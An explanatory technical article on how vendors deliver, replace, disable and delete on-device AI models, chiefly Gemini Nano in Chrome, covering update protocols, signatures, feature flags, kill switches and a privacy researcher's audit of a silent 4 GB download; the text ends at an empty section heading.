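# How Android, Chrome, Apple and Windows deliver, replace and delete on-device AI models

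## What it takes to withdraw a model from a device

An on-device model is an AI model that a phone or computer stores and runs itself, so the user's text or pictures do not have to go to a data centre. Google, Apple and Microsoft ship these models with their software. The models summarise pages, rewrite messages and edit images, and many of these features work offline. The larger models take up several gigabytes.

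Withdrawing a model here means ending the use of one version of it across many devices. A vendor may do this because the model gives dangerous answers or has a security flaw. A court or regulator may order it off the market, or an IT department may not want it on staff computers. A company can retire a model in its own data centre by changing its own machines, but to withdraw one from a hundred million laptops, it has to reach each laptop over a connection that may be slow, metered or switched off. Another difficulty is that each copy of the model consists of several files.

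### The parts of a model package

Most of a model's size comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that Gemini Nano, the language model in Google's Chrome browser, takes up about 4 gigabytes when installed.

An adapter is a much smaller file that specialises the base model for one task. The common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores a correction to the base weights without changing them. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. The adapter holds two thin matrices, B (4,000 by r) and A (r by 4,000), and the layer uses W + BA in place of W. If the rank r is 16, the adapter holds 128,000 numbers for this layer, compared with 16 million in W. The correction only makes sense when added to the W it was trained on. According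 to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), a new base version therefore always needs new adapters. A developer in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes the same dependence for Apple's models, though according to a reply there, Apple supports no adapters from version 27 of its systems. Replacing the base weights can therefore break a feature if nobody has retrained its adapter.

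Weights and adapters need a runtime, the software that loads them and runs the calculations on the device's chips. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes a Windows AI component as a package of models, runtimes and layers fitted to the hardware.

There is also a small, easily overlooked configuration file. Chromium (2024), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, defines its format, which can include the text to wrap around a user's request, length limits, rules for suppressing output and the adapter's rank. An engineer at Island, which sells a browser to businesses, opened one of these files on a real machine. Island's *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026) reports that the instructions that turn Gemini Nano into a summariser arrive in a separate download and are not in the browser's source code.

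The main model often comes with a safety classifier, a second model that checks the text going into or out of it. Chromium once applied a single safety requirement to every feature, but the change *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature* moved the requirement into each feature's configuration. So if the classifier is missing, features that require it should stop working while the others continue.

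A feature needs all of its parts to run, so removing a configuration file of a few kilobytes can stop it as surely as removing 4 gigabytes of weights, and far more quickly. A stopped feature is therefore poor evidence that the weights are gone. Chromium's list of reasons for a model being unavailable includes one code for a model that will not become available and another for a model that is still waiting for files.

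### From the vendor's server to the disk

Vendors deliver large models in much the same steps, though the details differ. Chrome's steps are the easiest to follow because the code and the protocol are public. Chrome's component updater, which fetches add-on files separately from the browser itself, uses a protocol named Omaha, and Chromium publishes a draft specification of version 4.0.

1. The device checks whether it is eligible: whether it has the right chip, enough memory and enough free disk. The disk requirement can be far larger than the model. Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes free for its 4-gigabyte model, Kerns reports. Part of that margin presumably leaves room for the compressed and the unpacked copy side by side.

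2. The device sends a server a list of the components it has, with their version numbers. The server returns either "no update" or an instruction that contains the new version number, the download addresses, and the size and fingerprint of the file. The device always starts this exchange. An Omaha server cannot open a connection to a laptop, so even an urgent replacement waits for the laptop's next check.

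3. The device downloads the package from ordinary web servers. Small software updates often consist only of the differences from the last version, but Google sends Gemini Nano whole each time, because the weights can change so much between versions. Replacing the model costs every device the full download again.

4. The device checks the package's signature, which has its own section below.

5. The device unpacks the package, and with files this large the wait is noticeable. In *Model download might be unstable sometimes*, a thread in a Google discussion group, a participant explains that Chrome's progress bar now keeps its last tenth for the time after the download, because decompression took so long.

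6. The updater switches to the new version. The installer code in Chromium (2014) moves the unpacked files into a folder named after the version number, verifies them and passes the location to the rest of the browser. The configuration format also allows for test prompts with expected answers, to try the model after download.

7. The updater cleans up. Chromium's general-purpose installer does not delete the old folder when it installs the new one. It does so the next time it registers the component, normally when the browser next starts. On a computer whose owner never closes the browser, both versions can sit on the disk for weeks.

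Afterwards the device reports back to the server, with an error code if something failed. These reports give a vendor only a partial view of a withdrawal. The device sends each one without waiting for an answer, and a crash at the wrong moment loses it. Under the specification, a device should also report the new version after a successful installation even if the old one is still running. The protocol is anonymous, so a vendor can count devices but not identify those that have yet to update.

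Omaha has no instruction for deleting anything. A server can instruct a device to download, decompress, patch or install a file, or to run a program already in the component's folder. A vendor could in principle write such a program to delete the weights, or could send a newer version of the package that is almost empty. (The package that Island opened contained an empty model file, but only because its purpose was to carry the configuration.) Chromium's installer has an uninstall routine that removes every version of a component, but other code on the device has to call it, so deletion depends on what the software already on the device can do.

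### What a signature check settles

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing one byte of the file changes the fingerprint. To sign a package, the vendor combines the package's fingerprint with a secret key. The device verifies the result with a matching public key it already has. Chrome delivers its components as signed ZIP archives, according to Chromium's *Component Updater*, and the signature covers the archive's contents. If someone alters the weights in transit, the package fails the check.

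A valid signature proves where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since. The signature remains valid even if the model performs poorly or the vendor has withdrawn it.

Attackers can exploit that gap. *Security*, a document from the open update-system design The Update Framework, describes a rollback attack, in which the attacker serves an old, genuine but flawed version as an update. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving files the device has already seen, so the device never detects a newer version. The remedies are to reject anything older than what the device has already seen, and to let trust expire unless the vendor renews it.

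A vendor that discovers a fault in version 3.2 will often want to go back to 3.1, but the rollback protection in a well-designed updater blocks this. Under Omaha, a device accepts a downgrade only if its own request allowed one, and by default it does not. The obvious workaround is to publish the old weights again as 3.3. In a freeze, a device behind a hostile or broken network keeps using the withdrawn model, and its owner sees nothing wrong unless the updater can recognise stale responses.

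### Replace, disable, delete

Replacing a model means installing another version in its place. Disabling it means stopping software from using it while its files stay on the disk. Deleting it means removing the files. People use "remove" and "turn off" loosely for all three, and the difference matters when somebody has to show that a model is gone.

A hypothetical laptop has a summarising feature. A folder named 3.1 holds 4 gigabytes of weights, an adapter, a configuration file and a safety classifier. The vendor finds a fault in version 3.1.

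| Action | On the disk afterwards | The feature | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with 3.2 | Folder 3.2, and folder 3.1 until clean-up | Works, using 3.2 | The old folder goes at a later restart |
| Disable | Folder 3.1, unchanged | Off | One changed setting brings 3.1 back into use |
| Delete, downloads still allowed | No model folder | Off for now | An app calls the feature and 3.1 arrives again |
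| Delete, downloads blocked | No model folder | Off | Nothing, until somebody lifts the block |

Disabling is the simplest of these options, since it requires no large file transfers, and the easiest to undo. It is enough if the worry is the feature's output, but not if the weights themselves are the problem, for instance because a court has ruled that the vendor may not distribute them.

Deleting a model from a device may not remove every copy. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* acknowledge that a browser cannot keep people from seeing the weights on their own machines. Anyone who can read the file can copy it to a USB stick, where no delivery channel can delete it. Backups can also preserve a model unintentionally. On Apple computers, Chromium's installer excludes component folders from backups because the browser can download the files again.

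Withdrawing a model from a device requires deleting its files and preventing the device from downloading them again. An updater treats a missing folder as a model that has not been installed yet. Sims reported in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that Chrome downloads the Gemini Nano folder again after a user deletes it by hand. In a statement to Android Authority, Google pointed to a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads.

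A model download can be blocked on the vendor's servers or on the device. If the servers stop offering a version, no device can download it from them again, including devices not yet sold. If a device stops requesting the model, the block works whatever the servers offer, but it may also keep out a repaired version. On a single device, the block should come before the deletion, because the updater may otherwise download the model again between the two steps.

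### Routes to the device, and who can use them

A change can reach the laptop by three routes. The most disruptive is a full operating-system update, which people put off because it usually requires a restart. Apple's adapter toolkit took its version numbers from the operating system, a sign of how closely model and operating-system updates can be linked.

A separate update for one component or app is lighter. Microsoft updates its AI components through Windows Update, separately from the main Windows feature updates. On Android, the AICore system service stores Gemini Nano and runs it for apps. According to Chromium, the main drawback of separate components is that the browser has to handle a missing component. That requirement helps with withdrawal, because software written to tolerate a missing model should not break when someone deletes the model.

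The simplest method is a server-side switch, a setting that the vendor changes on its own servers and that devices pick up without installing new software. A switch can disable a feature as soon as devices check in, but it frees no disk space unless the software on the device already contains code that deletes the files when the setting changes. The small configuration file that Island found has much the same effect as a switch, because a vendor could send out a new one to change what a feature does, or stop it working, without removing the weights.

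Besides the vendor, an administrator can change or remove a model by policy on all the computers in a company or school, and a user can do so in the settings of a single computer. Software on the device can also do so automatically, as when Chrome deletes Gemini Nano because the disk is nearly full. A vendor cannot rely on this automatic cleanup to withdraw a faulty model, because the cleanup doesn't check for faults and may leave the model on any laptop with enough free space.

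These parties can also block one another's actions. An Omaha request can carry a flag indicating that the device will ignore any update instruction. An administrator who froze updates to keep the company's laptops stable has also unintentionally blocked the vendor's later replacement for a faulty model.

Anyone who has to withdraw a model, or judge a vendor's assurance that it could do so, therefore needs to answer five questions for each platform. Which of the actions are possible, and do they include blocking another download? Who can trigger them? What conditions must be met, such as the device being online, having free disk space, restarting, or belonging to an organisation that manages it? How long does the process take for the typical device and for the last one? What evidence supports each of these answers?

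How far to trust these answers depends on the evidence behind them. A vendor's documentation describes what the vendor intends. Source code is better evidence of what one version of the software will do, but it does not show which settings the vendor's servers send out, and the code that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome is not part of the open-source project, as Island points out. Measurements by outsiders show what happened, but usually on only a few machines.

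## Replacing and deleting Gemini Nano in Chrome

This section draws on Google's description of the model's life cycle, the installer's public source code, and a download that a privacy researcher timed to the second on a Mac in April 2026. Google can replace Gemini Nano on a computer once the user opens Chrome on an unmetered connection. Chrome can also delete the model, but Google documents no command for deleting a particular version from every computer, and Chrome can download a deleted model again.

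### From a web page's request to weights.bin

Chrome's installer does not include Gemini Nano. According to Google, Chrome downloads the model when a web page first calls a create() function, such as Summarizer.create(), in one of the built-in AI APIs that use it. For the download to start, the user must also have clicked, tapped or typed on the page (Google, 2024).

Chrome then runs a small graphics program, called a shader, to estimate how fast the computer's graphics chip (GPU) would run the model. Fast computers get a variant with about 4 billion weights, and slower ones get a variant with about 2 billion. A computer without a suitable GPU may still run the model on its main processor, an option Google introduced in October 2025 (Google, 2025). Running the model on the GPU requires more than 4 GB of graphics memory, while running it on the main processor requires 16 GB of ordinary memory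 and four cores. Chrome does not download the model to computers that meet neither set of requirements.

The source code for the speed test, in Chromium (2023), sorts computers into five classes from "very low" to "very high". A computer falls into the lowest class if it has less than 3,000 MB of graphics memory or if the model would write fewer than 5 tokens (word fragments) a second on it. For other computers, the class depends mainly on how fast the model reads, with boundaries at 50, 75, 150 and 500 tokens a second. The top two classes also require 5,500 MB of graphics memory. Google can change all these defaults remotely. Comments in the code still give the upper three boundaries as 100, 250 and 750, so someone has probably lowered them since.

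Chrome requires at least 22 GB of free disk space on the volume that holds its profile, according to Google's developer page. The Help Center page that Kerns described in August 2026 gives the figure as about 20 GB. These may be the same limit in different units, since 20 binary gigabytes are 21.5 decimal ones, but 22 GB is the safer figure for planning. A computer with less free space may never get the model. Singer, a developer in Google's early preview programme, tried all the troubleshooting advice without success and suspected the disk check. Chrome records the result of that check when it registers the model with the component updater, which means adding it to the list of components to keep up to date.

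Chrome then delivers the model like any other component. The model's installer is in the same Chromium folder as those for revoked security certificates and hyphenation rules. In Chromium (2024), the code that shows download progress to web pages watches the component updater for the model's identifier. Once Chrome has checked and unpacked the signed package, it puts the files, including the large weights.bin, in a subfolder of OptGuideOnDeviceModel named after the version.

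Guides give different locations for that folder. Island's engineer found it on a Mac directly inside the browser's data folder. Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* places it one level further down on Windows, in the user's profile folder, so it is worth checking both places. Island's copy belonged to Chrome Canary, a test version with its own data folder, so a computer with both Canary and ordinary Chrome can hold two copies.

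### Replacing the model

According to Google, Chrome checks for a new base model when the browser starts, and checks for new adapters and other supporting files once a day. A corrected adapter could reach a running browser within about a day, but a corrected base model may not arrive until the user restarts Chrome. Google gives no interval for base model checks in a browser that stays open for weeks, and the general-purpose installer in Chromium 141 has no schedule of its own.

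When the server offers a new version, Chrome downloads the complete model in the background while it keeps using the old one. It then switches new requests to the new version without a restart, but a prompt running during the switch can fail. If the user closes the browser during a first download, Chrome resumes the download the next time it starts, as long as that is within 30 days. Interrupted replacement downloads presumably resume the same way.

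The conditions for a first download also apply to updates, except that Chrome skips the initial disk check if a model is already present. A laptop with 15 GB free could not install Gemini Nano for the first time, but if it already has the model, it can receive a corrected version. Chromium's source code change *Disable model updates over metered connetions* stops Chrome from attempting model updates on metered connections, so a laptop that goes online only through a phone's hotspot may keep a faulty model for as long as the operating system treats the hotspot as metered.

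A person can read the model's version number on Chrome's internal page chrome://on-device-internals, but a web page cannot query it. A developer who learns that one version gives dangerous answers therefore cannot block only that version, and must either drop the feature for all visitors or wait for Google to replace the model.

Each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so replacing the base model before retraining its adapters could break some features. The proofreading API needs an adapter, so it would presumably stop working on updated computers, while features that use only the base model would keep working.

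Chromium's installer can install an earlier version, but the update request does not allow a downgrade by default. When a package arrives, the installer logs the installed and incoming version numbers without comparing them, so it will install an older version if the updater passes one on. The next time Chrome registers the component, the installer looks for the version that the updater last recorded. It uses the highest-numbered version only if it cannot find the recorded one, and then deletes the other version folders. A leftover folder with a higher number would therefore not undo the downgrade.

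### What makes Chrome delete the model

According to Google's documentation, Chrome automatically deletes the model's files if the disk is filling up, a company's policy forbids the feature, or the computer has failed some other eligibility criterion for 30 days. The user can also turn off a setting named On-device AI.

| Cause of deletion | Who can bring it about | How the model can return |
|---|---|---|
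| Low disk space | Anyone who fills the disk | A page calls create() and the disk has enough room again |
| Enterprise policy | An administrator, on managed computers | The administrator lifts the policy and a page calls create() |
| 30 days without meeting the criteria | Nobody directly: the features go unused or the hardware no longer qualifies | The computer qualifies again and a page calls create() |
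| On-device AI turned off | The user | The user turns the setting back on |

None of these is an order from Google to delete a particular version. Google's remote feature flags come closer, but they control features and don't act directly on the files.

Google doesn't publish the disk threshold, but it must be below about 16 GB. A computer that just meets the 20 GB requirement has about that much space free after installing the model, and a higher threshold would make Chrome delete the model at once. Microsoft's Edge browser, which is also built on Chromium, deletes its own model when free space drops below 10 GB, according to 0dev's *Chrome and Edge Require 20GB Free Disk Space for Local AI Models*. Chrome may well use a similar threshold, but a news digest about another browser is weak evidence for that. An administrator can remove the model with the GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings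 policy, which is a better method than deliberately filling the disk.

The 30-day rule is vague. Google says that eligibility "may include API usage and device capability", which suggests that Chrome should delete an unused model after about a month, but Google doesn't list what counts as use. Scam detection, which runs on Gemini Nano in the background, might keep the model in place for a user who has never opened an AI feature.

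A computer can fail the hardware test after it has received the model, and the files then stay on the disk for a while although nothing can use them. Chromium's *fix bug where on-device model isn't available when it should be* addressed an early bug that affected computers in this state. When a computer's performance class became eligible again, Chrome did not detect the change, so the installed model remained unavailable.

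Chrome can purge the model at any time, even while a prompt is running, so a user may get an error halfway through a summary. The model may also be available when a web page loads and then disappear while the page is still open. Developers have to write their pages to handle this, but it is an advantage when withdrawing a model, because users cannot delay the deletion by keeping the model busy.

A success code from Chromium 141's uninstall routine shows only that Chrome has scheduled the deletion. In the source code, the routine queues the deletion and reports success without waiting for it to run. If the browser shuts down before the task starts, Chrome skips it. If the operating system fails to delete a folder, the routine logs a message for developers and moves on to the next one. This is how the general installer behaves, and Chrome's code for the large model may check again later.

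Chrome keeps the adapters for 30 days after deleting the base model, presumably to avoid downloading them again if the model is reinstalled. They are useless without the base weights, but a court order or company rule that covers "the model and its derivatives" might still apply to them.

### The download on an untouched profile

The most detailed outside measurement is in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a That Privacy Guy post by the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff. On 23 April 2026, Hanff created a new Chrome data folder on a Mac for an automated privacy test of 100 websites. A program opened each site, waited five minutes and closed Chrome before opening the next. Nobody used a keyboard or mouse in that profile or opened any of Chrome's AI features. On 29 April, during a clean-up, Hanff found 4 GB of model files in the data folder.

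macOS keeps its own log of files that programs create, move and delete, and Chrome cannot edit it. From this log Hanff reconstructed what had happened on the afternoon of 24 April:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:38:54 | Chrome creates the OptGuideOnDeviceModel folder |
| 16:47:22 | Chrome starts unpacking weights.bin, at the same time as two small security and browser updates |
| 16:53:22 | Chrome moves weights.bin to its final place, in a subfolder named 2025.8.8.1141 |

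The whole process took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. The post says it happened on a Tuesday, although 24 April was a Friday, but this doesn't affect the logged times. In Chromium's source code, the installer creates the component's folder when it registers the component, before any download. The first eight and a half minutes therefore probably cover the update check and the download, and the last six probably cover the unpacking. These times will vary with the connection and the machine.

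Chrome's own records in the profile match the operating system's log. They contain the same version number and show that Chrome had tried once to validate the model, which Hanff takes as a sign that Chrome had already run it. They also list the results of the hardware test, including 36,864 MB of graphics memory. The computer was well above the minimum requirements.

Hanff also found that Google's separate updater program had downloaded a 7 MB file on 20 April, three days before the profile existed. An hourly background job starts the updater whether or not Chrome is open. According to Hanff, the file is a control component that gives Chrome the location of the weights, which Chrome then downloads itself. The log is good evidence that Chrome, rather than the updater, downloads the weights, because it shows Chrome's own unpacker handling them. It is less certain that the 7 MB file is a control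 component. Chromium's installer derives a component's identifier from its signing key, but the identifier in Hanff's log has the form that Google's updater uses for whole programs. The file may have been an update to the updater itself.

A test on one computer shows that Chrome can install the model without any action by the user, but not how often this happens or whether it happens on older machines and in long-used profiles. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* adds a second Mac, on which the reporter found the same file in the same place. Because the reporter was not observing a fresh Chrome profile, this does not show how the file got there. Hanff's estimates of carbon emissions depend on assumed totals of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion devices. Google has not published a number.

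Hanff's post also argues that the download breaches Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent for storing information on a user's device unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A file-system log can show when the file arrived, but not whether scam detection counts as a requested service or what Chrome's terms allow.

The version number also gives an idea of how often Google replaces the base model. In August 2025, Leung (2025) asked in *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?* how to find the version in use, and another participant answered with 2025.06.30.1229. Hanff's Mac received 2025.8.8.1141 in April 2026, and Island's engineer still had that version in June 2026. If the numbers are dates, Google went from one version to the next in under six weeks and then kept the second in use for at least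 ten months. Google describes updates to the model as regular, but these three readings suggest that it replaces the 4 GB base model fairly rarely. They cannot rule out other releases for other hardware.

### Downloads without a request, and files that return

Hanff's result seems to contradict Google's account, in which a page's first create() call triggers the download. Chrome requires a click or keystroke before that call can succeed, and there were none in Hanff's profile. According to Google's own page, availability(), which websites use to check whether the model is ready, can also start the download shortly after a fresh profile starts up, if scam detection is active. This may explain the result, because Hanff's profile was a day old and was loading one website after another, any of which might have called availability().

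The other explanation is a feature flag, a kind of server-side switch. Hanff found one named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload switched on in the profile that received the model, and takes it to be the trigger. This is the more likely cause, since the flag's name also matches the activity in the log. A test on the same Mac with the flag turned off would have shown whether the flag was responsible.

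Under either explanation, Google's page describes the usual trigger for the download, and Chrome has at least one other. The page dates from October 2025, six months before the audit, and Google may have extended background downloads in between. But in June 2026 Island's engineer still wrote that the model arrives only after a site requests it. A company that wants to keep the model off its computers has to block the download rather than rely on staff to avoid AI features.

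Whether Chrome downloads a deleted model again depends on how it was deleted. Chrome purges the model when some condition for having it no longer holds. Google says that Chrome does not automatically download a purged model again. It waits for a new create() call first. People who deleted the folder by hand saw it return because deleting the folder removes only the files, and Chrome still has the model on its list of components to maintain.

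If a user deletes the model files by hand, Chromium's source code shows that the installer looks for a version folder at the next registration, finds none and registers the component as version 0.0.0.0. The update server then receives the same information as it would from a computer that has never had the model, so it normally offers the current version. Kerns reports that Google now warns on its Help Center page that removing the files by hand neither disables the features nor prevents later downloads.

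Chrome can download the model again after a purge. If low disk space caused the purge, any website with a summarise button can trigger the download once the user has freed enough space and clicks the button. It is unclear how Google's rule applies to background downloads, because the rule predates Hanff's audit and the audit did not include a purge. Chrome might therefore restore a purged model in the background on computers where that flag is on. An enterprise policy or the On-device AI setting avoids this uncertainty, since both are meant to remove the model and keep it off the device.

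### Google's reply and the On-device AI setting

Google responded to the controversy on 6 May 2026 in a statement to Android Authority (Kerns, 2026, *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*). A spokesperson said that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024, that the model powered scam detection and tools for developers without sending data to the cloud, and that it would uninstall itself if the device was low on resources. In February, Google had begun rolling out a setting to remove the model. "Once disabled the model will no longer download or update," the spokesperson said. Google did not explain in the statement why the model was on a profile that nobody had used.

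The On-device AI setting is under System in Chrome's settings. Turning it off deletes the local models and stops Chrome from installing them again. It is the only simple control for home users that does both. Android Authority reproduced a Reddit user's screenshot that shows weights.bin disappearing after the setting was turned off. In August, Kerns reported that Chrome used about 1.5 GB of storage on a Mac with the on-device features off, too little to include a 4 GB model.

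In May, though, many people did not have the setting, according to Android Authority's removal guide. Kerns could not find it on a Mac on the day of Google's statement. A staged rollout, in which some installations receive the setting before others, would explain the gaps. Instructions to update Chrome and turn off "On-device AI" may therefore fail on a fully updated browser.

The feature list in Hanff's Chrome profile tied the visibility of the setting to the same rollout experiment as the background download. Hanff concludes that installation begins before the user has any way to refuse it, but the list alone supports only the weaker conclusion that the download and the setting became available together. A user who looked in the right place might have found the setting in time, but Chrome did not prompt users to look.

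Android Authority describes a longer method for people who don't have the setting. The user opens chrome://flags, a page of experimental options, disables optimization-guide-on-device-model and prompt-api-for-gemini-nano, and relaunches Chrome. The user then closes Chrome completely and deletes the OptGuideOnDeviceModel folder. Android Authority warns that a later Chrome update might reset the flags and bring the model back. An administrator's policy works better for a fleet of computers because it doesn't depend on each user finding the right page.

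Some AI features don't use Chrome's on-device generative models and may still run after Chrome removes them, according to Google's support page, as quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Chrome also has dozens of smaller models for tasks such as judging notification requests, which it keeps in a different folder. Seeing an AI button after deleting Gemini Nano therefore doesn't by itself mean that the deletion failed.

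## Switching off Chrome's models from Google's servers

Chrome's smaller models recognise the language of a page, detect phishing sites and check text for unsafe content. They arrive through the optimization guide, a part of the browser that processes machine learning models from a Google service, according to Chromium's *Optimization Guide*. Google can remove one of these models from Chrome by leaving it out of the service's reply. It has no equally direct way to remove the larger Gemini Nano. It can disable Gemini Nano or block some downloads of it by changing Chrome's feature flags remotely, but the 4 GB file may stay on the disk.

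### How a missing entry deletes a model

The prediction manager, part of the optimization guide, keeps the smaller models up to date. Its source code in Chromium (2019) shows that it sends Google's service a list of the models that Chrome's features have registered to use, with the version number of each one it has loaded. The list also includes the version of TensorFlow Lite (the runtime for these models) that the browser supports.

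The service's reply can have three outcomes for each model. Here is an invented exchange with one of each:

| Model | Version in the request | Google's reply | What Chrome does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language detection | 7 | An entry with no download address | Keeps version 7 |
| Phishing detection | 42 | An entry for version 43, with a download address | Downloads version 43 and switches to it |
| Text safety | 12 | No entry | Removes version 12 from its store |

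Under the message format in Chromium (2019), the service sends a download address only if the browser's copy of a model is out of date, so Chrome keeps its language detection model. Chrome first checks whether its store already holds version 43 of the phishing detection model, because browser profiles can share models. If it doesn't, Chrome downloads the file and passes it to the phishing detector without a restart.

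The text safety model is in the request but missing from the reply, so Chrome removes it from the store with the reason code kNoModelInGetModelsResponse and tells the features using it that they no longer have a model. This doesn't need a restart either. The prediction manager doesn't wait for the store to confirm the deletion, so a feature can lose its model before Chrome deletes the files from disk.

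If the request fails, for example because the connection breaks, Chrome deletes no models. But if it receives a valid reply with no entries, Chrome would delete every model in the request, so a fault on Google's servers could have the same effect as a deliberate withdrawal.

Undoing such a mistake may take a browser restart. In the 2025 version of the code, Chrome removes the model from its store but leaves the version number in a list in memory. Until the browser restarts, its requests still list version 12 of the text safety model. If Google put version 12 back in the meantime, the service would treat the browser's copy as current and send no download address. Chrome also uses that memory to list downloaded models on its internal diagnostic pages, so a deleted model can still appear there.

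Google can go back to an earlier version more easily than with Omaha, the protocol that delivers Gemini Nano, because the prediction manager checks only whether the version number is different, not whether it is higher. If version 43 were faulty, Google could offer version 42 again without renumbering it. But this code also has no protection of its own against a rollback attack.

### Which models the rule misses

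Chrome applies the deletion rule only to models it requests, and it requests only models that a feature has registered to use. If Google turns off a feature so that it no longer registers, Chrome stops requesting the feature's model, and the model's absence from the reply doesn't trigger deletion. To delete a model by leaving it out of the reply, Google should keep the feature running until browsers have removed the file.

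The prediction manager also sends no request if component updates are off, so an administrator who turns them off blocks deletions as well as new versions. Developers can also override a model by making Chrome use a local file instead. *Optimization model override metadata* (V. A., 2025) describes an attempt to do this for phishing detection. The prediction manager leaves a model overridden this way out of its request, so Google can neither replace nor delete it.

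Within these limits, the service can select a model based on the browser's language, operating system or experiment group, so Google could withdraw a model that fails in German from German-language browsers alone.

The message format also lets Google specify how long a model remains valid in the browser's storage. Chrome should delete the model after that period unless Google has marked it to be kept. This could remove a model from a laptop that cannot reach Google's servers, as long as Chrome still runs on it. Google has not published the periods it uses.

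Chrome probably sends these requests about once a day when the browser is in regular use. A test file for the prediction manager, in Chromium (2019), uses an interval of 24 hours plus a random delay. Google may have changed the value since, but according to its developer documentation, Chrome also checks for adapters and other supporting files once a day.

The deletion rule was in Chromium's code in 2025 and probably still applies. Developers had moved the prediction manager to another folder by August of that year, as a test file in Chromium (2019) shows, but moving it does not in itself change the rule. Debian's *models.proto*, a copy of the message format from Chromium 140, has the same structure as before. Anyone relying on the rule can check for kNoModelInGetModelsResponse in the source code of their Chrome version.

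Google has published no case in which it used a missing entry to withdraw a faulty model, but it has deleted models through a browser update. *Write model downloads to somewhere in the profile dir* (Chang, 2022), a change to Chromium's source code, moved downloaded models to a new location because the old folder was growing out of bounds. It also deleted the old files and their records, to "get users out of a bad state". The deletions reached only computers that installed the update.

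### How Chrome receives its feature flags

A feature flag is a named setting in Chrome's code that turns a function on or off. Some flags also carry numbers, such as a minimum amount of memory. According to Chromium's *flag guarding guidelines*, Google changes flags through its variations service, whose server is called Finch internally, so that it can respond faster to outages and needs fewer new builds of the browser. Other companies that build browsers on Chromium can run their own servers, so Google's changes to Chrome do not necessarily reach their users.

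Desktop Chrome fetches its flag settings when it starts and then every 30 minutes by default, according to the scheduling code in Chromium (2013). Google can change this interval remotely. But Chrome normally fixes the values of its flags at startup, so a setting that arrives later takes effect only at the next launch. A browser that has been open for three weeks may still be using an old value, even if it received the new one within half an hour of Google making the change.

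In July 2026, peter.sh, which generates a list of flags from Chromium's source code, listed the flag OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload as off by default. Hanff's audit in April found it on, so the value probably came from Google's server. The audit restarted Chrome for each website, which gave a newly fetched flag many chances to take effect.

If Google turned this flag off again, each browser would fetch the change and stop background downloads after its next restart. A web page could still trigger a download of Gemini Nano through a built-in AI API, and any copy already on the disk would stay there.

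### What flags can do to Gemini Nano

Several other flags affect the large model more directly. The table gives their defaults from the July 2026 list and the likely effect of changing each one. Google has not published a case where it changed any of these flags to withdraw a version of Gemini Nano.

| Flag | Default | Change Google could make | Likely effect on Gemini Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptimizationGuideOnDeviceModel | On for Windows, Mac and Linux | Turn it off | Chrome stops using and downloading the model; the file stays at first |
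| OptimizationGuideModelExecution | On | Turn it off | Features can no longer run the model; the file stays at first |
| OnDeviceModelPerformanceParams | On | Raise the hardware thresholds | Some or all computers no longer qualify; Chrome may delete the file after 30 days |
| OptimizationGuidePredictionModelKillswitch | Off | Turn it on for named versions | None on the weights, but it can block smaller models that Gemini Nano's features need |

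Users who remove the model manually start by turning off the OptimizationGuideOnDeviceModel flag, and the result gives some idea of what a remote change would do. According to BGR's *Google Chrome Just Silently Installed A 4GB AI Model On Your Device*, this step should stop the download, but users still have to delete the weights themselves.

Chrome might still delete the file later under its 30-day eligibility rule, but Google's documentation does not specify whether a disabled flag makes a computer ineligible. If a disabled flag does have that effect, Google could remove Gemini Nano from most computers by turning off one flag and waiting 30 days.

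Google could also switch the models off less directly, by setting the required graphics memory, a flag parameter in Chromium, higher than any ordinary computer has. By default, Chrome repeats its hardware test only after a browser update, so Google would have to wait for one or turn on another flag, OnDeviceModelFetchPerformanceClassEveryStartup, which makes Chrome repeat the test each time it starts.

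The 30 days would presumably start when a computer fails the new test. Computers that also qualify through their main processor might keep using the model, because the graphics thresholds may not apply to them.

These changes all affect every version of Gemini Nano. If version 3.1 is faulty and 3.2 works, turning off the on-device model also disables it on computers that already have 3.2. Google could limit the disruption by turning the flag back on once most computers have the new version. But if turning the flag off also blocks downloads, as BGR's instructions suggest, computers cannot download 3.2 until the flag is back on.

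### Kill switches for particular models

Chrome has a kill switch for specific versions of a model, called OptimizationGuidePredictionModelKillswitch. According to its description in the source code, it stops Chrome from serving those versions to the features that use them, and is for emergencies in which a bad version has caused crashes or other critical failures. The description doesn't cover deleting the versions' files.

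This switch works on models that the prediction manager delivers, so it does not cover weights.bin, which comes through the component updater. None of the on-device model or optimization guide flags on the July list is a kill switch for named versions of Gemini Nano.

Google may switch off Gemini Nano with a flag because replacing the model is slow. Chromium's flag guidelines exempt features delivered through the component updater from needing a flag, because Google can replace a bad component with a fixed one. That is reasonable for a small file, but fixing Gemini Nano requires a new 4 GB download. A laptop on a metered connection could probably receive a flag change long before it received new weights.

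Google's engineers made a similar argument for the phishing detector in a comment in Chromium (2017). They wrote that Chrome runs this model on a large share of page visits, so crashes matter even if few users have a bad version. The detector therefore has its own kill switch, which also stops the optimization guide from distributing the model. The switch is meant to deal with the "long-tail component versions" that remain in use while engineers fix the cause.

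Turning on the phishing switch would disable the detector and block new copies of its model. It might also prevent the old copy from being deleted. If Chrome stops distribution by no longer registering the detector, its request will omit the model and the deletion rule will not apply. There is no public record of Google using either kill switch.

Google can also keep a feature working without its local model. Another flag in the same file makes Chrome on Android send scam detection queries to a model on Google's servers instead of the one on the device. Users stay protected while the local model is out of use, but Chrome has to send data off the phone.

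### Stopping Gemini Nano through its supporting files

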